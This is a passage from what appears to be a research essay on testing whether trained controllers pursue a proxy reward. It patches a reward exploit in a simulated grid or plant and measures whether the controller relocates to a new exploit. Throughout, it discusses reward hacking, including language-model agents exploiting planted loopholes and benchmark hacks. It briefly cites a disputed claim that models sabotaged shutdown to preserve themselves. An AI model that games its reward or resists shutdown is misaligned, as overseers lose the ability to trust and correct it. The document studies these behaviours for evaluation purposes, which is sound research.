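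The patch then has to block the physical effect, and blocking one command may not be enough. Suppose the engineers choose the weaker line but rate it at 70 MW instead of 55. Opening A still puts 80 MW on B, so the patch seems to work. But if the controller opens A and also sets s to 15, B drops to 70 MW and the alarm stops. C is then at 50 MW, 167% of its rating. This would look like relocation, although the controller has only added a second step to the original exploit. With a 55 MW rating the patch works, because lowering B to 55 MW would take a shift of 37.5 MW and the phase shifter can supply only 30.

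A patch can be incomplete in many more ways on a larger grid. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) studied controllers on a contest grid with 35 substations. The grid allowed 59 line-switching actions, 66,918 ways to regroup substation connections and 80 generator adjustments. More than 97.9% of the regroupings were at one heavily connected substation. Many of these probably affect power flows similarly, so locking one breaker might leave other commands that take nearly all the power off the same line.

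The simulator can also undo a patch by itself. In the contest that Lehna and colleagues describe, a line that stays overloaded for three consecutive steps disconnects automatically. If this rule applied to the three-line grid, locking A's breaker would achieve very little, because the controller could keep sending the blocked command for 15 minutes until the protection system disconnected A and silenced the alarm. The second exploit would also work for only 15 minutes. Line C, at 133%, would then trip and leave A with 72 MW, which would soon set off the alarm again. The example works only with automatic disconnection switched off.

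According to Grid2Op's documentation page *Reward*, a controller can simulate an action before taking it and receive the reward that the simulation predicts. The engineers have to decide whether this forecast includes the patch. If it doesn't, it will keep predicting that opening A works, and a controller that relies on it may repeat the old action for that reason alone.

### Proving that the second route is open and pays

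In the three-line grid, a script that sets s to 24 in every step is enough to prove that the second exploit exists. The script should run under exactly the same rules as the controller. In the contest grid, for instance, a controller has to wait before acting on the same line, substation or generator again, so a script that ignored the wait could use a route that no controller can.

The controller's list of actions may also be much shorter than the simulator's. Lehna and colleagues built on an earlier contest entry whose makers tried all 66,918 regroupings in simulation and kept 208 that had often helped. If a second exploit needed one of the discarded actions, it would be possible in the simulator but not for that controller. Lehna and colleagues list no Grid2Op action that sets a phase shifter, so anyone using Grid2Op would have to build the second route from substation actions. The three-line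 grid needs only a short custom program.

To show that the controller gains by switching to the second exploit, the engineers should compare the exploit's score with that of the best legitimate behaviour available. In the grid, the exploit scores 0 and the highest-scoring legitimate remedy scores −6.7, so the controller gains only 6.7 points a step. Comparing the exploit with the designers' intended remedy, which scores −20, would overstate that gain. In the plant, the exploit scores −20 and the best legitimate behaviour scores −50, so the controller gains 30 points an hour.

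A small margin makes a failure to relocate hard to interpret, because trained controllers are seldom exactly optimal. In one test by Bloor and colleagues, a common learning algorithm held the reactor's concentration slightly off target for two of three setpoints, even though tracking the setpoint was its only task. A controller with similar errors could miss a 6.7-point gain, so the miss would not be evidence about its goal. Tripling the price of local generation would raise the margin to 20 points and leave the rest of the example unchanged.

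When a plant is too complicated for a tester to script a route by hand, an optimiser can search for one. Bloor and colleagues measure how far their trained controllers fall short of an oracle, a program that calculates near-optimal actions from a perfect model of the process and advance knowledge of every disturbance. A tester could run the oracle twice in the patched plant, once to maximise the proxy and once to maximise it within the designers' limits. The difference between the two scores is the gain from exploiting. If it is close to zero, the patch has probably closed every route worth exploiting, and the plant can't be used for a relocation test.

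Plants with more than one control are better candidates for this test. PC-Gym also includes an extraction column, in which gas removes a dissolved substance from a liquid and the controller sets both flow rates. One trained controller tracked the target almost as closely as the oracle did, but it varied the gas flow, which the oracle kept constant. Neither was exploiting anything, but they show that the same equipment can be run in two different ways with nearly the same result.

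### Choosing what the controller can observe

The result of a frozen test can depend on whether the test shows the controller that a breaker is locked. Many controllers respond only to the current observation. If the lock is hidden, such a controller receives the same observation as before and sends the same command. According to the Grid2Op documentation, the simulator replaces an illegal action with no action. A then stays connected and overloaded, and a controller that always gives the same response to the same observation will keep repeating the blocked command, even if it would have used the phase shifter had it known about the lock.

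A hidden patch can still change the controller's observations. The Grid2Op tutorial *02 Observation* lists among them each line's loading, whether it is connected, and how many steps it has been overloaded. The overload count rises while the command fails. But a controller that always opened A promptly in training would rarely have experienced a long overload, so its response to one may be more or less arbitrary.

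The engineers can instead make the patch visible by adding a signal that shows whether the breaker is locked. The signal has to vary during training. If it is always off, training can't teach the network what it means, and switching it on later only adds an unfamiliar input. But if the breaker is sometimes locked during training while A is overloaded, the controller can learn the second exploit by trial and error, which defeats the purpose of freezing the controller. One compromise is to lock the breaker during training only when demand is below 100 MW. The controller can then learn that a locked breaker doesn't respond, without practicing other ways to silence the alarm. It is an open question whether controllers would learn this from harmless cases, so the engineers should check before the test.

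Whether the controller can see the patch matters less in a retrained test, because it gets a low score for its blocked command and can learn to respond differently even if the patch is hidden. The engineers should include the patch's visibility when they report the result, since a frozen controller that fails to relocate under a hidden patch may have had no usable sign that its old exploit had stopped working.

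### Recording the results and calculating a relocation rate

Grid2Op can record the intended objective separately. It trains a controller on a single reward but can calculate and return others alongside it. In the three-line grid, the training reward would cover A, B and the cost of generation, while a second score would record the overload on C. The controller must not receive the second score, and the engineers shouldn't use it to choose which version of the controller to test. Selecting the version with the lowest overload on C would indirectly bring the intended objective into training.

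The main result can then be expressed as a relocation rate. The engineers run the controller in pairs, once in the original simulator and once in the patched one, with the same starting conditions and the same pattern of demand. They keep the pairs in which it used the first exploit in the original. If there are N of these, the relocation rate is:

R = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N) / N

Here mᵢ is 1 if the patched run of pair i meets all of the following conditions, and 0 otherwise:

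- Its proxy score is higher than the best legitimate behaviour could reach in the same conditions.
- The separate measurement shows that the intended objective fails by more than a margin fixed in advance.
- The proxy outcome comes about through different physical effects from those of the first exploit.

In the grid, with demand at 120 MW, the conditions require a score above −6.7, more than 30 MW on C, and A still in service. Shifting 24 MW meets all three conditions, and so does shifting 18 MW with 2 MW of local generation. The legitimate mix does not meet the first two. In the plant, the score must be above −50, more than 1,000 g/h must reach the river, and the low reading must come from added water.

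Suppose the engineers run 200 pairs and the controller opens A in 160 of the original runs. In the patched versions of those 160, it overloads C with the phase shifter in 96, keeps sending the blocked command in 40, uses a legitimate remedy in 16 and does something unclassifiable in 8. The relocation rate is 96/160, or 0.60. Dividing by all 200 pairs would give 0.48, but would include pairs in which the controller had no exploit to relocate. The other three counts should appear next to the rate, because the rate alone doesn't distinguish a controller that sends the blocked command in the remaining 64 runs from one that switches to local generation in all of them.

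The engineers must also set the length of each patched run, because some controllers choose their actions partly at random. A controller might try to open A in almost every step but have a 1% chance in each step of setting the phase shifter high enough to silence the alarm. In the original grid this hardly ever matters, because opening A ends the alarm straight away. With the breaker locked, the controller has about an 11% chance of finding the phase shifter by accident within 12 steps and a 39% chance within 50. A rate of 0.39 could therefore come from a long run alone, so it means little without a comparison with suitable control conditions.

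## Why would a new route show that a controller pursues the proxy?

A relocation rate only describes behaviour. To get from "the controller used the phase shifter after the breaker was locked" to "the controller pursues a silent alarm", engineers need an argument:

1. A controller with a memorised quirk opens line A at a certain pattern of flows, whether or not this silences the alarm.
2. A controller that pursues the proxy opens A only because this silences the alarm.
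3. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in the original grid, and the patch separates them. A is overloaded as before, but only the phase shifter now silences the alarm at no cost.
4. The explanations therefore predict different responses to the patch, and the controller's response counts in favour of whichever one predicted it.

The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely relocation is under proxy pursuit than under a quirk. Suppose that a controller pursuing the proxy would relocate with a probability of 0.70, since trained controllers are imperfect, and that one with a quirk would find the phase shifter by chance with a probability of 0.05. Relocation is then 14 times as likely under proxy pursuit, while a failure to relocate is only about three times as likely under a quirk (0.95 against 0.30). Starting from even odds, one relocation raises the probability of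 proxy pursuit to 93%, and one failure lowers it to 24%. Further runs of the same controller add much less evidence, because they mostly repeat the same behavior.

Both probabilities are invented, and the real ones depend on how the controller learned and what it can observe. Psychologists faced the same difficulty with rats much earlier.

### Rats that met a blocked path

In the first half of the twentieth century, stimulus–response theories held that learning strengthens the link between what an animal senses and what it does. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes a popular comparison of the time, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. The psychologist Edward Tolman thought this was far too simple an account of a rat in a maze, and argued that rats learn what leads where. Either view can explain why a rat runs down the same path to food every day.

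Tolman and Charles Honzik tried to separate them in 1930 with a maze that had a short, a middle and a long path to the food. The short and middle paths joined before the end and shared their last stretch. With every path open, the rats preferred the short one. When a block closed it before the join, they learned to take the middle path. The experimenters then moved the block to the shared stretch. The rats ran into it, turned back and mostly chose the long path. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* reproduces this behaviour with simulated animals, which get 12 trials with every path open and 156 more over the next 13 days, before the final test on day 15.

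The result is interesting because the rats skipped the middle path. When the short path was blocked, a rat with a ranked list of habits would have tried the middle path next, which the same block had also closed. To go straight to the long path, a rat had to know, in some form, that one block closed both routes.

A more famous experiment has held up less well. In the sunburst maze of 1946, Tolman and two colleagues trained 56 rats to reach food by a winding path, then blocked it and offered many new ones. The rats favoured a path that pointed straight to where the food had been, which suggested they could work out a shortcut. But *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis, notes that the only light in the room was a lamp behind the food, so the rats could have been heading for the light. It also found that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of shortcutting.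 *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* reports that people in a virtual version didn't show the effect either. Blocking a path is a sound idea, but one striking new route is weak evidence that a controller pursues the proxy.

### Pressing a lever for spoiled food

In the 1980s, Anthony Dickinson, Christopher Adams and others instead left the route open and made the outcome unpleasant. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams in which rats learned to press a lever for food. He then paired the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the rats developed an aversion to it. Finally, he returned them to the lever, which no longer delivered food, and counted their presses.

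Rats with moderate training pressed less. This suggests that the food had been their reason for pressing, since nothing else about the lever had changed. Rats with much longer training kept pressing, and *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* notes that many later studies replicated this effect of overtraining. Researchers still use this method. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed less for a flavoured drink after 45 minutes of free access to that drink than after 45 minutes of free access to a different flavour.

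Withholding the food matters because if spoiled food had arrived after each press, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing was no longer worthwhile. A drop in pressing would then have shown only that they can learn. A frozen test rules out the same explanation for a controller's behavior.

Devaluation changes what an outcome is worth, whereas a patch changes which actions lead to it. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task that tests people on each change separately. They first learn two sequences of three stimuli that end in different rewards. Experimenters then swap either the two rewards or the two third stimuli, and people choose between the starting points without going through the full sequences again. A learner can pass one version and fail the other, so a controller that adapts to a new price for local generation may be unable to adapt to a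 locked breaker.

*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a devaluation doesn't fully work, researchers mistake goal-directed actions for habits, because someone who still somewhat likes the food has a reason to keep working for it. A relocation test can go wrong in the same way. If a patch leaves the blocked command partly effective, for instance because protection equipment disconnects the line after a few steps anyway, a controller that pursues the proxy would have a reason to keep using that command, and would look like one with a quirk.

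The other worry is overtraining. The same rats at the same lever could have passed or failed depending on how long they had practised, so a result may reflect the stage of training more than a lasting trait. It isn't clear that longer training makes a neural network less sensitive to outcomes. Engineers could check this with fairly little effort by saving copies of the controller at several points in training and testing each one.

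### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formalises much the same idea by defining an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if it knew that its customers responded differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

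The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. Its best choice is to step right. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way more often than not, a mouse that is after the cheese and knows about the ice will step left to end up on the right. A mouse with a habit of stepping right will keep doing so and miss the cheese most of the time.

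Changing the ice corresponds to a patch because it alters what an action does but not the reward. Moving the cheese is closer to devaluation. Kenton and colleagues propose using this kind of adaptation to test whether a system is trying to influence something or merely happens to influence it. Relocation tests rely on nearly the same reasoning.

Their definition also raises a problem for frozen tests. It lets a system adapt only to changes it is aware of, and the mouse might become aware of the ice through repeated trials. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that a trained policy with fixed weights is in general not an agent, because it won't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. They instead treat the whole training process as the agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. By this standard, a retrained controller that relocates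 its exploit shows that training pursues the proxy, which engineers already knew because they wrote the score.

A frozen controller can still behave differently after a patch if its observations reveal the patch and its policy contains a suitable response. It is then following the same rule with a new input. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) criticise the earlier definition because it requires someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", and whether a system counts as an agent can depend on those labels. A breaker lock, for example, could be labelled as a change in how the grid works or as just another variable to observe. The label matters little to engineers, who want to know whether the controller relocates its exploit in either case.

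### Putting a number on goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. MEG builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may credit a system with goals to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. It measures how much better we can predict a controller's choices by assuming it optimises a given score than by assuming it chooses at random.

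For a single choice among n actions, the assumption "it optimises the score U" becomes a prediction in which each action a has the probability

p(a) = exp(β U(a)) / Σ exp(β U(a′))

The sum runs over all the actions. The number β represents competence. At zero all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the prediction concentrates on the actions with the highest score. MEG uses whichever β predicts best:

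MEG = max over β of E[ log p(a) ] − log(1/n)

E is the average over what the controller does, and the logarithms are natural. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse chooses between left and right and knows where the cheese is. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, its MEG is 0.19. If it always goes to the cheese, its MEG is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

The three-line grid gives similar numbers if the controller chooses one of four actions: open A, shift 24 MW, generate 20 MW in the town, or do nothing. In the original grid, these score 0, 0, −20 and −100. With A's breaker locked, the command to open A has no effect, so it scores −100.

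| Controller | MEG, original grid | MEG, breaker locked |
|---|---|---|
| Opens A, then keeps sending the blocked command | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Opens A, then moves to the phase shifter | 0.69 | 1.39 |

Both controllers get 0.69 in the original grid, out of a maximum of 1.39 for four actions. They fall short because two of the actions earn the top score, so assuming that a controller maximises its score isn't enough to predict which of the two it will choose. Once the breaker is locked, only the phase shifter earns the top score, and a controller that chooses it every time reaches 1.39.

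The blocked command also gets 0.69 because β can be negative. Sending that command is one of the two worst actions in the patched grid, so assuming that the controller is trying to get a low score predicts it fairly well. MacDermott and colleagues note this property and suggest giving the measure a minus sign whenever the controller does worse than random choice. With that correction, when the breaker is locked, the measure falls from 0.69 to −0.69 for the controller that keeps sending the blocked command and rises to 1.39 for the one that relocates. An engineer should use the signed version here.

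MEG is also a strict measure. If we treat the invented results of the 160 paired runs as the behaviour of one controller, it relocates with probability 0.60, repeats the blocked command with probability 0.25, generates locally with probability 0.10 and does nothing with probability 0.05. Its MEG in the patched grid is only about 0.13. This is low because the controller sends a useless command a quarter of the time, and the score separates good actions from bad ones so sharply that a controller trying to maximise it should rarely do that.

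Reaching a goal is weaker evidence that a controller pursues it when the goal is easy to reach. MacDermott and colleagues trained optimal policies in a small grid of squares with a cliff along one edge, and widened the target from one square to four. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies did well. A relocation test likewise provides stronger evidence if few actions silence the alarm. If half the available commands did so, a controller choosing at random would appear to relocate the exploit half the time.

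The measure can't identify the goal on its own. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a target only through certain intermediate variables, the system must appear at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. In the three-line grid, the controller's actions affect the score only through the flows on A and B and the cost of generation. A controller that pursues the score will therefore also appear to pursue those flows and that cost. To separate such candidates, Kenton and colleagues suggest cutting the link between the intermediate variable and whatever follows from it, then checking whether the system still adapts. Here that would mean removing the alarm from the score and retraining the controller, which is a different experiment from a relocation test.

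A MEG measurement also applies only to the conditions in which it was made. MacDermott and colleagues say that a spurious goal may predict behaviour well in one set of conditions and badly in another, and they leave to later work a version of MEG that compares behaviour across changes in conditions. A relocation test makes that comparison for one change. An engineer could fit the competence parameter β on the original runs, then check how well the same score, with the same β, predicts behaviour in the patched runs.

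### What each kind of learner does when the breaker is locked

The prediction that a controller pursuing the proxy will relocate its exploit assumes that it can. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) tried to explain how brains plan by simulating several learning methods in mazes based on Tolman's. Their results apply quite directly to controllers, because the differences between the methods come from what each one stores.

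| Learner | What it keeps from training | Frozen, lock hidden | Lock made known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy without memory | An action for each observation | Repeats the command | Depends on what training taught it about the signal |
| Q-learning | A value for each action | Repeats the command | Takes the next stored value |
| Successor representation | Expected future situations and, separately, their rewards | Repeats the command | Corrects its expectations only near the lock |
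| Planner | A model of the grid | Repeats the command | Works out a new best action |

A fixed policy without memory must repeat the blocked command if its inputs don't show the lock, whatever it was trained for. A policy that remembers its recent commands could detect that the breaker isn't responding and try a different command, even with frozen weights, if training encouraged it to learn this.

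**Q-learning** estimates the total future reward for each action in each situation and picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the estimates, rescaled for easy reading, are 9 for opening A, 8 for the phase shifter and 5 for local generation. The two exploits earn the same score in the original grid, but the phase shifter's estimate is a little low because the controller tried it less often in training. If engineers mask the command to open A, meaning that they remove it from the list of choices, the controller switches to the phase shifter at the first step without any planning.

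This result is real but modest. The stored value is 8 because the phase shifter silenced the alarm during training, so the controller's choice does depend on the proxy, but only as it was then. If the phase shifter had broken down on the same day, the stored value would still be 8 and the controller would still choose the phase shifter. Masking the old command also weakens the argument from likelihoods, because a controller that picks at random among the three remaining actions uses the phase shifter a third of the time. Relocation is therefore only about twice as likely under proxy pursuit (0.70) as under random choice (0.33).

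Without a mask, a frozen Q-learning controller keeps sending the blocked command because the command's value is still 9. If the controller keeps learning, it can change very quickly. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an outcome now worth 0, two failed attempts lower that value from 9 to 7.3.

Tolman and Honzik's shared stretch suggests a way to test whether a controller follows a ranked list or chooses more flexibly. Suppose line A has a breaker at each end, and opening either takes the line out of service. The stored values are 9 for the near breaker, 8.7 for the far one and 8 for the phase shifter. The patch holds the line in service, so neither breaker works, and the controller receives a signal showing this. The engineers mask only the near breaker. A controller that follows its ranked list tries the far breaker and gets stuck, as a rat with ranked habits would have got stuck on the middle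 path. One that chooses actions by their consequences uses the phase shifter.

**A successor representation** splits the stored value into two parts:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) w(s′)

M(s, s′) is how often the learner expects to visit situation s′ after starting from s, with later visits counting for less, and w(s′) is the reward there. If a reward changes, the learner updates w, and every value that depends on it changes at once, so Russek and colleagues' learner found the shortest path to newly placed food without further practice. But when they put a barrier on its usual path and let it discover the barrier from the neighbouring square, it corrected M only for that square, so it still headed for the barrier from its starting square.

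This would hardly show in the three-line grid, because opening A takes a single step. It would matter on a grid where the exploit needs preparation, such as regrouping a substation some time before opening the line. There, the controller would respond sensibly to a new price for local generation but still make all the preparations for an exploit that no longer works.

**A planner** stores a model of what each action does and uses it to compute each choice anew. Model-predictive control, a common method in process plants, does this at every time step. It finds the sequence of actions with the best predicted score over a short horizon, carries out the first action, then repeats the search. Once its model includes the lock, such a controller relocates immediately. At a demand of 120 MW, any phase-shifter setting from 20 to 30 MW scores 0, so the score doesn't favor settings that put less power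 on line C.

Engineers can predict from a planner's objective function that the planner will relocate an exploit, so they learn little from testing it. The test is more useful for a trained network, because nobody has written down what the network optimises.

Some methods, such as Dyna, lie in between. Dyna stores values as Q-learning does but updates them between decisions by replaying past or imagined steps. Russek and colleagues found that it solved all their tasks with enough replay and none without it. In one task, they allowed a related method 10,000 replayed steps before its next choice. Replay during the pause between patch and test can therefore determine the result. Replay has to be off in a frozen test because it changes what the controller has stored.

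### How much a new route shows

Russek and colleagues report that if a method's design makes it fail a task, no choice of parameters will let it pass, but a method that can pass will fail if its parameters are badly chosen. Relocation in a demanding test therefore rules out some kinds of controller, whereas failure to relocate rules out very little, because the controller may have lacked the memory, model or signal it needed. With a memoryless policy and a hidden lock, both explanations predict the blocked command with certainty, so the test provides no evidence.

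Engineers should therefore report the kind of learner they tested along with the relocation rate. They should also test the controller on a harmless task, with no exploit, where a controller sensitive to outcomes could switch to a new route. If the controller can't find a second route to its intended goal, its failure to find a new exploit doesn't show whether it pursues the proxy.

The three-line grid can test how closely the controller's use of the phase shifter tracks the proxy, as well as whether it uses the phase shifter at all. A fixed setting of 24 MW silences the alarm only while demand is at most 124 MW. Between 124 and 130 MW, silencing it takes a larger shift, up to the full 30 MW. At 128 MW, a controller that has stored a single fallback setting will leave the alarm sounding, while one that adjusts the setting according to its effect on the alarm will raise it to at least 28 MW.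 If training never included demand in that range, a correct adjustment is harder to explain as practised behaviour, although a network may also produce it by extending a smooth pattern learned at lower demand.

A new route shows that the controller's behaviour depends on the proxy outcome over some range of changes. Finding how wide that range is requires further patches.

### Does a thermostat have goals too?

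A sceptic can object that this standard attributes goals to far too many systems. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C despite open windows and cold nights. If holding an outcome steady against interference is enough to count as having a goal, then thermostats and all optimisers have goals, and finding one in a grid controller is not a discovery.

Kenton and colleagues' definition excludes the ordinary thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold. Only the thermostat together with its designers counts as an agent, since designers who knew about the rewiring would have built it differently. The thermostat responds to the open window by running the same heater for longer, so that case is not a counterexample.

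The objection is harder to dismiss for a slightly better heating system. Suppose it has a heat pump, and an electric heater that starts if the room stays cold for half an hour. If the heat pump is disabled, the heater still brings the room to 20 °C by a different route. No exploit is involved, but this is otherwise exactly the behavior a relocation test is meant to detect, and a timer and a switch are enough to produce it.

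We can accept the example. To say that a system pursues an outcome is to predict what it will do when circumstances change, and that prediction may hold over a narrow or a wide range of changes. "It pursues 20 °C" correctly predicts that the electric heater will start, but fails if someone then rewires that heater to cool. Anyone with the wiring diagram could have predicted both results without mentioning goals.

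A trained network has no such diagram. Its weights are available, but nobody can yet read from them what a large controller will do after an arbitrary patch. A short description that predicts its behaviour, such as "the controller pursues the proxy", is therefore useful even if it is only roughly right. Engineers who dislike the word "pursue" can read the description as a forecast of what the controller will do after the next patch.

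## Which other explanations predict a new route, and what rules them out?

A controller can find another exploit, as forecast, for reasons that have little to do with the proxy. In research on language models, for example, one study claimed that some models sabotage shutdown mechanisms to preserve themselves. A later investigation found that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the first study as an example of research without the controls that would separate such explanations.

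Relocation has similar alternative explanations. When a controller starts using the phase shifter after engineers lock A's breaker, it may have learned to do so after that patch, or it may have learned both exploits long before. The unfamiliar situation may have made it behave erratically, or it may have a legitimate reason to use the phase shifter.

### Learning after the patch

Testing a frozen controller rules out the possibility that it learned the second exploit afresh. To freeze it, engineers have to fix the weights and turn off replay. Many training programs also rescale observations with running averages, which shift as new data arrive, so engineers have to fix those too.

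A controller with memory can still learn within a run. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built text games with planted loopholes, including a version of Wordle, the word-guessing game, with the answer hidden in a file. Language models played ten games in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often took several games to find and use the file, although nobody was training them. Engineers should therefore clear a controller's memory before each patched run and note the step at which it first uses the new route. Trial and error within the run can't explain a well-chosen phase-shifter setting in the first step.

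A frozen test is uninformative for a memoryless policy that can't observe the lock, so the engineers can instead let training continue and measure how long the policy takes to start using the second exploit. Suppose a controller trained from scratch in the patched grid needs 400,000 steps before it uses that exploit in half its runs, and the controller that had learned the first exploit needs only 20,000. Part of the difference may come from general knowledge of how the grid responds to commands.

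The engineers can measure how much grid knowledge helps by training a third group of controllers on the intended objective in the original grid, then moving them to the patched grid and giving them the proxy score. If these controllers also need about 20,000 steps, the head start came from knowing the grid. If they need 200,000, the exploiter had probably learned something more specific. A slow exploiter is harder to interpret, because after long training a controller may choose its top-ranked action almost every time and rarely try others, whatever goal it learned.

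### Several exploits learned in advance

A frozen controller that switches to a new exploit may have practised both exploits during training and just be falling back on its second choice, as the Q-learning controller did when its first choice was masked.

Some controllers do seem to use more than one exploit. *BenchShield* (2026), a study of language-model agents on benchmark tasks, found reward hacking in 314 of 456 runs, and about a quarter of those 314 (80) contained more than one independent episode of it. Two episodes need not involve two different exploits, but with multiple episodes this common, a second exploit after a patch may have little to do with the patch.

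In the three-line grid, the engineers can start by searching the training logs for every step in which A was in service, the phase shifter was at 20 MW or more, and the alarm was silent at a demand of 120 MW. If there are thousands of such steps, the engineers can conclude from relocation only that the controller stored a second exploit and ranked it below the first.

A stricter test requires training in which the second route never improves the score. The engineers can keep the phase shifter out of service whenever demand is above 100 MW. Below that level neither monitored line is overloaded, so the setting never affects the score, though the controller can still observe that more shift means less flow on A. In the test, demand is 120 MW, and the engineers lock the breaker but leave the phase shifter in service, which they never did at that demand during training. If the controller now uses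 the phase shifter to silence the alarm, it has combined what it learned about flows with what it learned about the score.

Many controllers that depend on the proxy in some weaker sense will fail this test, so a failure is only weak evidence that a controller doesn't depend on the proxy. Whether a controller has a fixed stock of exploits or works out new ones still matters in practice, because enough patches will exhaust a fixed stock but may not stop a controller that works out new exploits.

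### Disturbance by an unfamiliar situation

Trained networks can perform worse after changes that look trivial. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered 17 Atari games, mostly in ways that made them easier for people. One change moved the shields in Space Invaders by a single pixel. Every type of agent they tested lost performance across the altered games. Earlier work had found that Pong agents rely on the position of the opponent's paddle to return the ball, so they play worse when the opponent stands still.

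A disturbed grid controller might move the phase shifter more or less at random, which could be mistaken for relocation. At a demand of 120 MW, any setting above 18.7 MW scores better than the best legitimate remedy and overloads C, so a controller that picks a setting between 0 and 30 MW at random and holds it would meet the conditions for relocation 38% of the time. At 128 MW, the setting must exceed about 25 MW, so the chance falls to 16%.

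A sham patch measures this effect. Suppose the real patch lowers line B's rating from 90 MW to 55 MW. A sham could raise the rating by the same 35 MW, to 125 MW, and leave the first exploit working. However, if the controller observes loading as a percentage of the rating, the real patch raises B's normal reading by 28 percentage points and the sham lowers it by only 12. Raising the rating to about 250 MW instead would match the size of the observed change.

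If the controller uses the phase shifter as often under the sham patch as under the real one, novelty is enough to explain that use. The difference between the two rates is the evidence of relocation.

Sham conditions can have effects of their own. In emergent misalignment, narrow training on harmful material seems to make a language model misbehave more widely. Gupta and colleagues instead trained a model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. But sham changes don't always have a detectable effect. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate small mazes, then reflected, rotated or transposed each maze or swapped its start and goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to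 its behaviour.

### Ordinary reasons for using the second device

Measuring the load on line C already separates most legitimate use of the phase shifter from exploitation. Engineers should also train a comparison group on the intended objective, with all three lines in the score, and run it in the patched grid. These controllers should settle near the legitimate mix of shifting and local generation. If imprecise control sometimes makes them overload C, the exploiters have to overload it more often than they do to rule out imprecision as the explanation.

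A further control stops the second route from affecting the proxy. The treatment plant suits this control better because adding clean water loses points. Suppose a controller has relocated to dilution after the patch to continuous measurement. The engineers then install a meter that corrects for the added water, so the reading stays at 15 mg/L however much the controller adds. Diluting now scores −120 and continuous treatment −50. A controller that added water only to lower the reading should stop, while one that adds it to flush the outlet pipe will continue. The original patch should not change what the meter measures, but this control has to. A frozen controller must observe both the valve and the reading to detect that adding water no longer lowers the reading.

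The same control would fail in the three-line grid, where shifting power carries no penalty, so a controller loses nothing by leaving a useless phase shifter on. Arghal and colleagues saw a similar effect with a key. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, their model collected the key in every run. With the door gone, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. The rate was 67.3% when the useless key lay on one of two equally short paths, so that collecting it didn't lengthen the route. They compared this last case with an identical maze without a key and found that the key's presence changed the model's path considerably. Engineers who cut a link should therefore penalize use of the second route and expect its use to fall well below the earlier rate, but perhaps not to zero.

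### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Real patch, frozen | Sham patch, frozen | Route that never paid in training, frozen | Second route cut from the proxy, frozen | Real patch, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy pursuit | Second exploit | First exploit | Second exploit, if it can infer the effect | Gives up the second exploit | Second exploit, early |
| Memorised quirk, with new learning after the patch | Blocked command | First exploit | Blocked command | Blocked command | Second exploit, no sooner than for others that know the grid |
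| Several stored exploits | Second exploit | First exploit | Blocked command | Keeps using the second exploit | Second exploit, early |
| Disturbance by novelty | Erratic | Equally erratic | Erratic | Erratic | Settles down, then learns like any other |
| Ordinary use of the second device | Uses it as the comparison group does | Uses it as before | Uses it as the comparison group does | Keeps using it | Uses it for its ordinary purpose |
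| Proxy pursuit without the ability to relocate | Blocked command or erratic | First exploit | Blocked command or erratic | Blocked command or erratic | Second exploit, possibly late |

A real controller may fit two rows of the table at once, for instance if it has stored several exploits and also reacts badly to novelty. The frozen conditions hardly distinguish a controller that has memorised a quirk from one that pursues the proxy but can't find a new route, so a negative result needs its own checks.

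### Checking a failure to relocate

The controller may be unable to operate the second route. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, dealt with this by testing the parts of a task separately. Their models built towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly. The researchers measured how well each model estimated heights when that was its whole task, and from this predicted how well it would build if it used its ability fully. Goal-directedness is then

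GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

The three-line grid allows this kind of check at a demand of 110 MW, where using the phase shifter is a legitimate remedy. With A's breaker locked, the controller has to find a phase shifter setting between 10 and 14 MW. If it can't, its failure to relocate at 120 MW isn't evidence about its goals.

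The formula can also correct a relocation rate. Suppose a controller relocates in 30% of runs, silences the alarm in 40% of the competence runs, and would do either by chance in 5% of runs. Its corrected rate is (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.40 − 0.05), or about 0.71. The controller therefore relocated in most of the cases where it was able to, even though the raw rate looks weak. Passing the competence check doesn't guarantee that a controller will use the skill elsewhere. Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested estimated heights reasonably well when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was part of a larger one.

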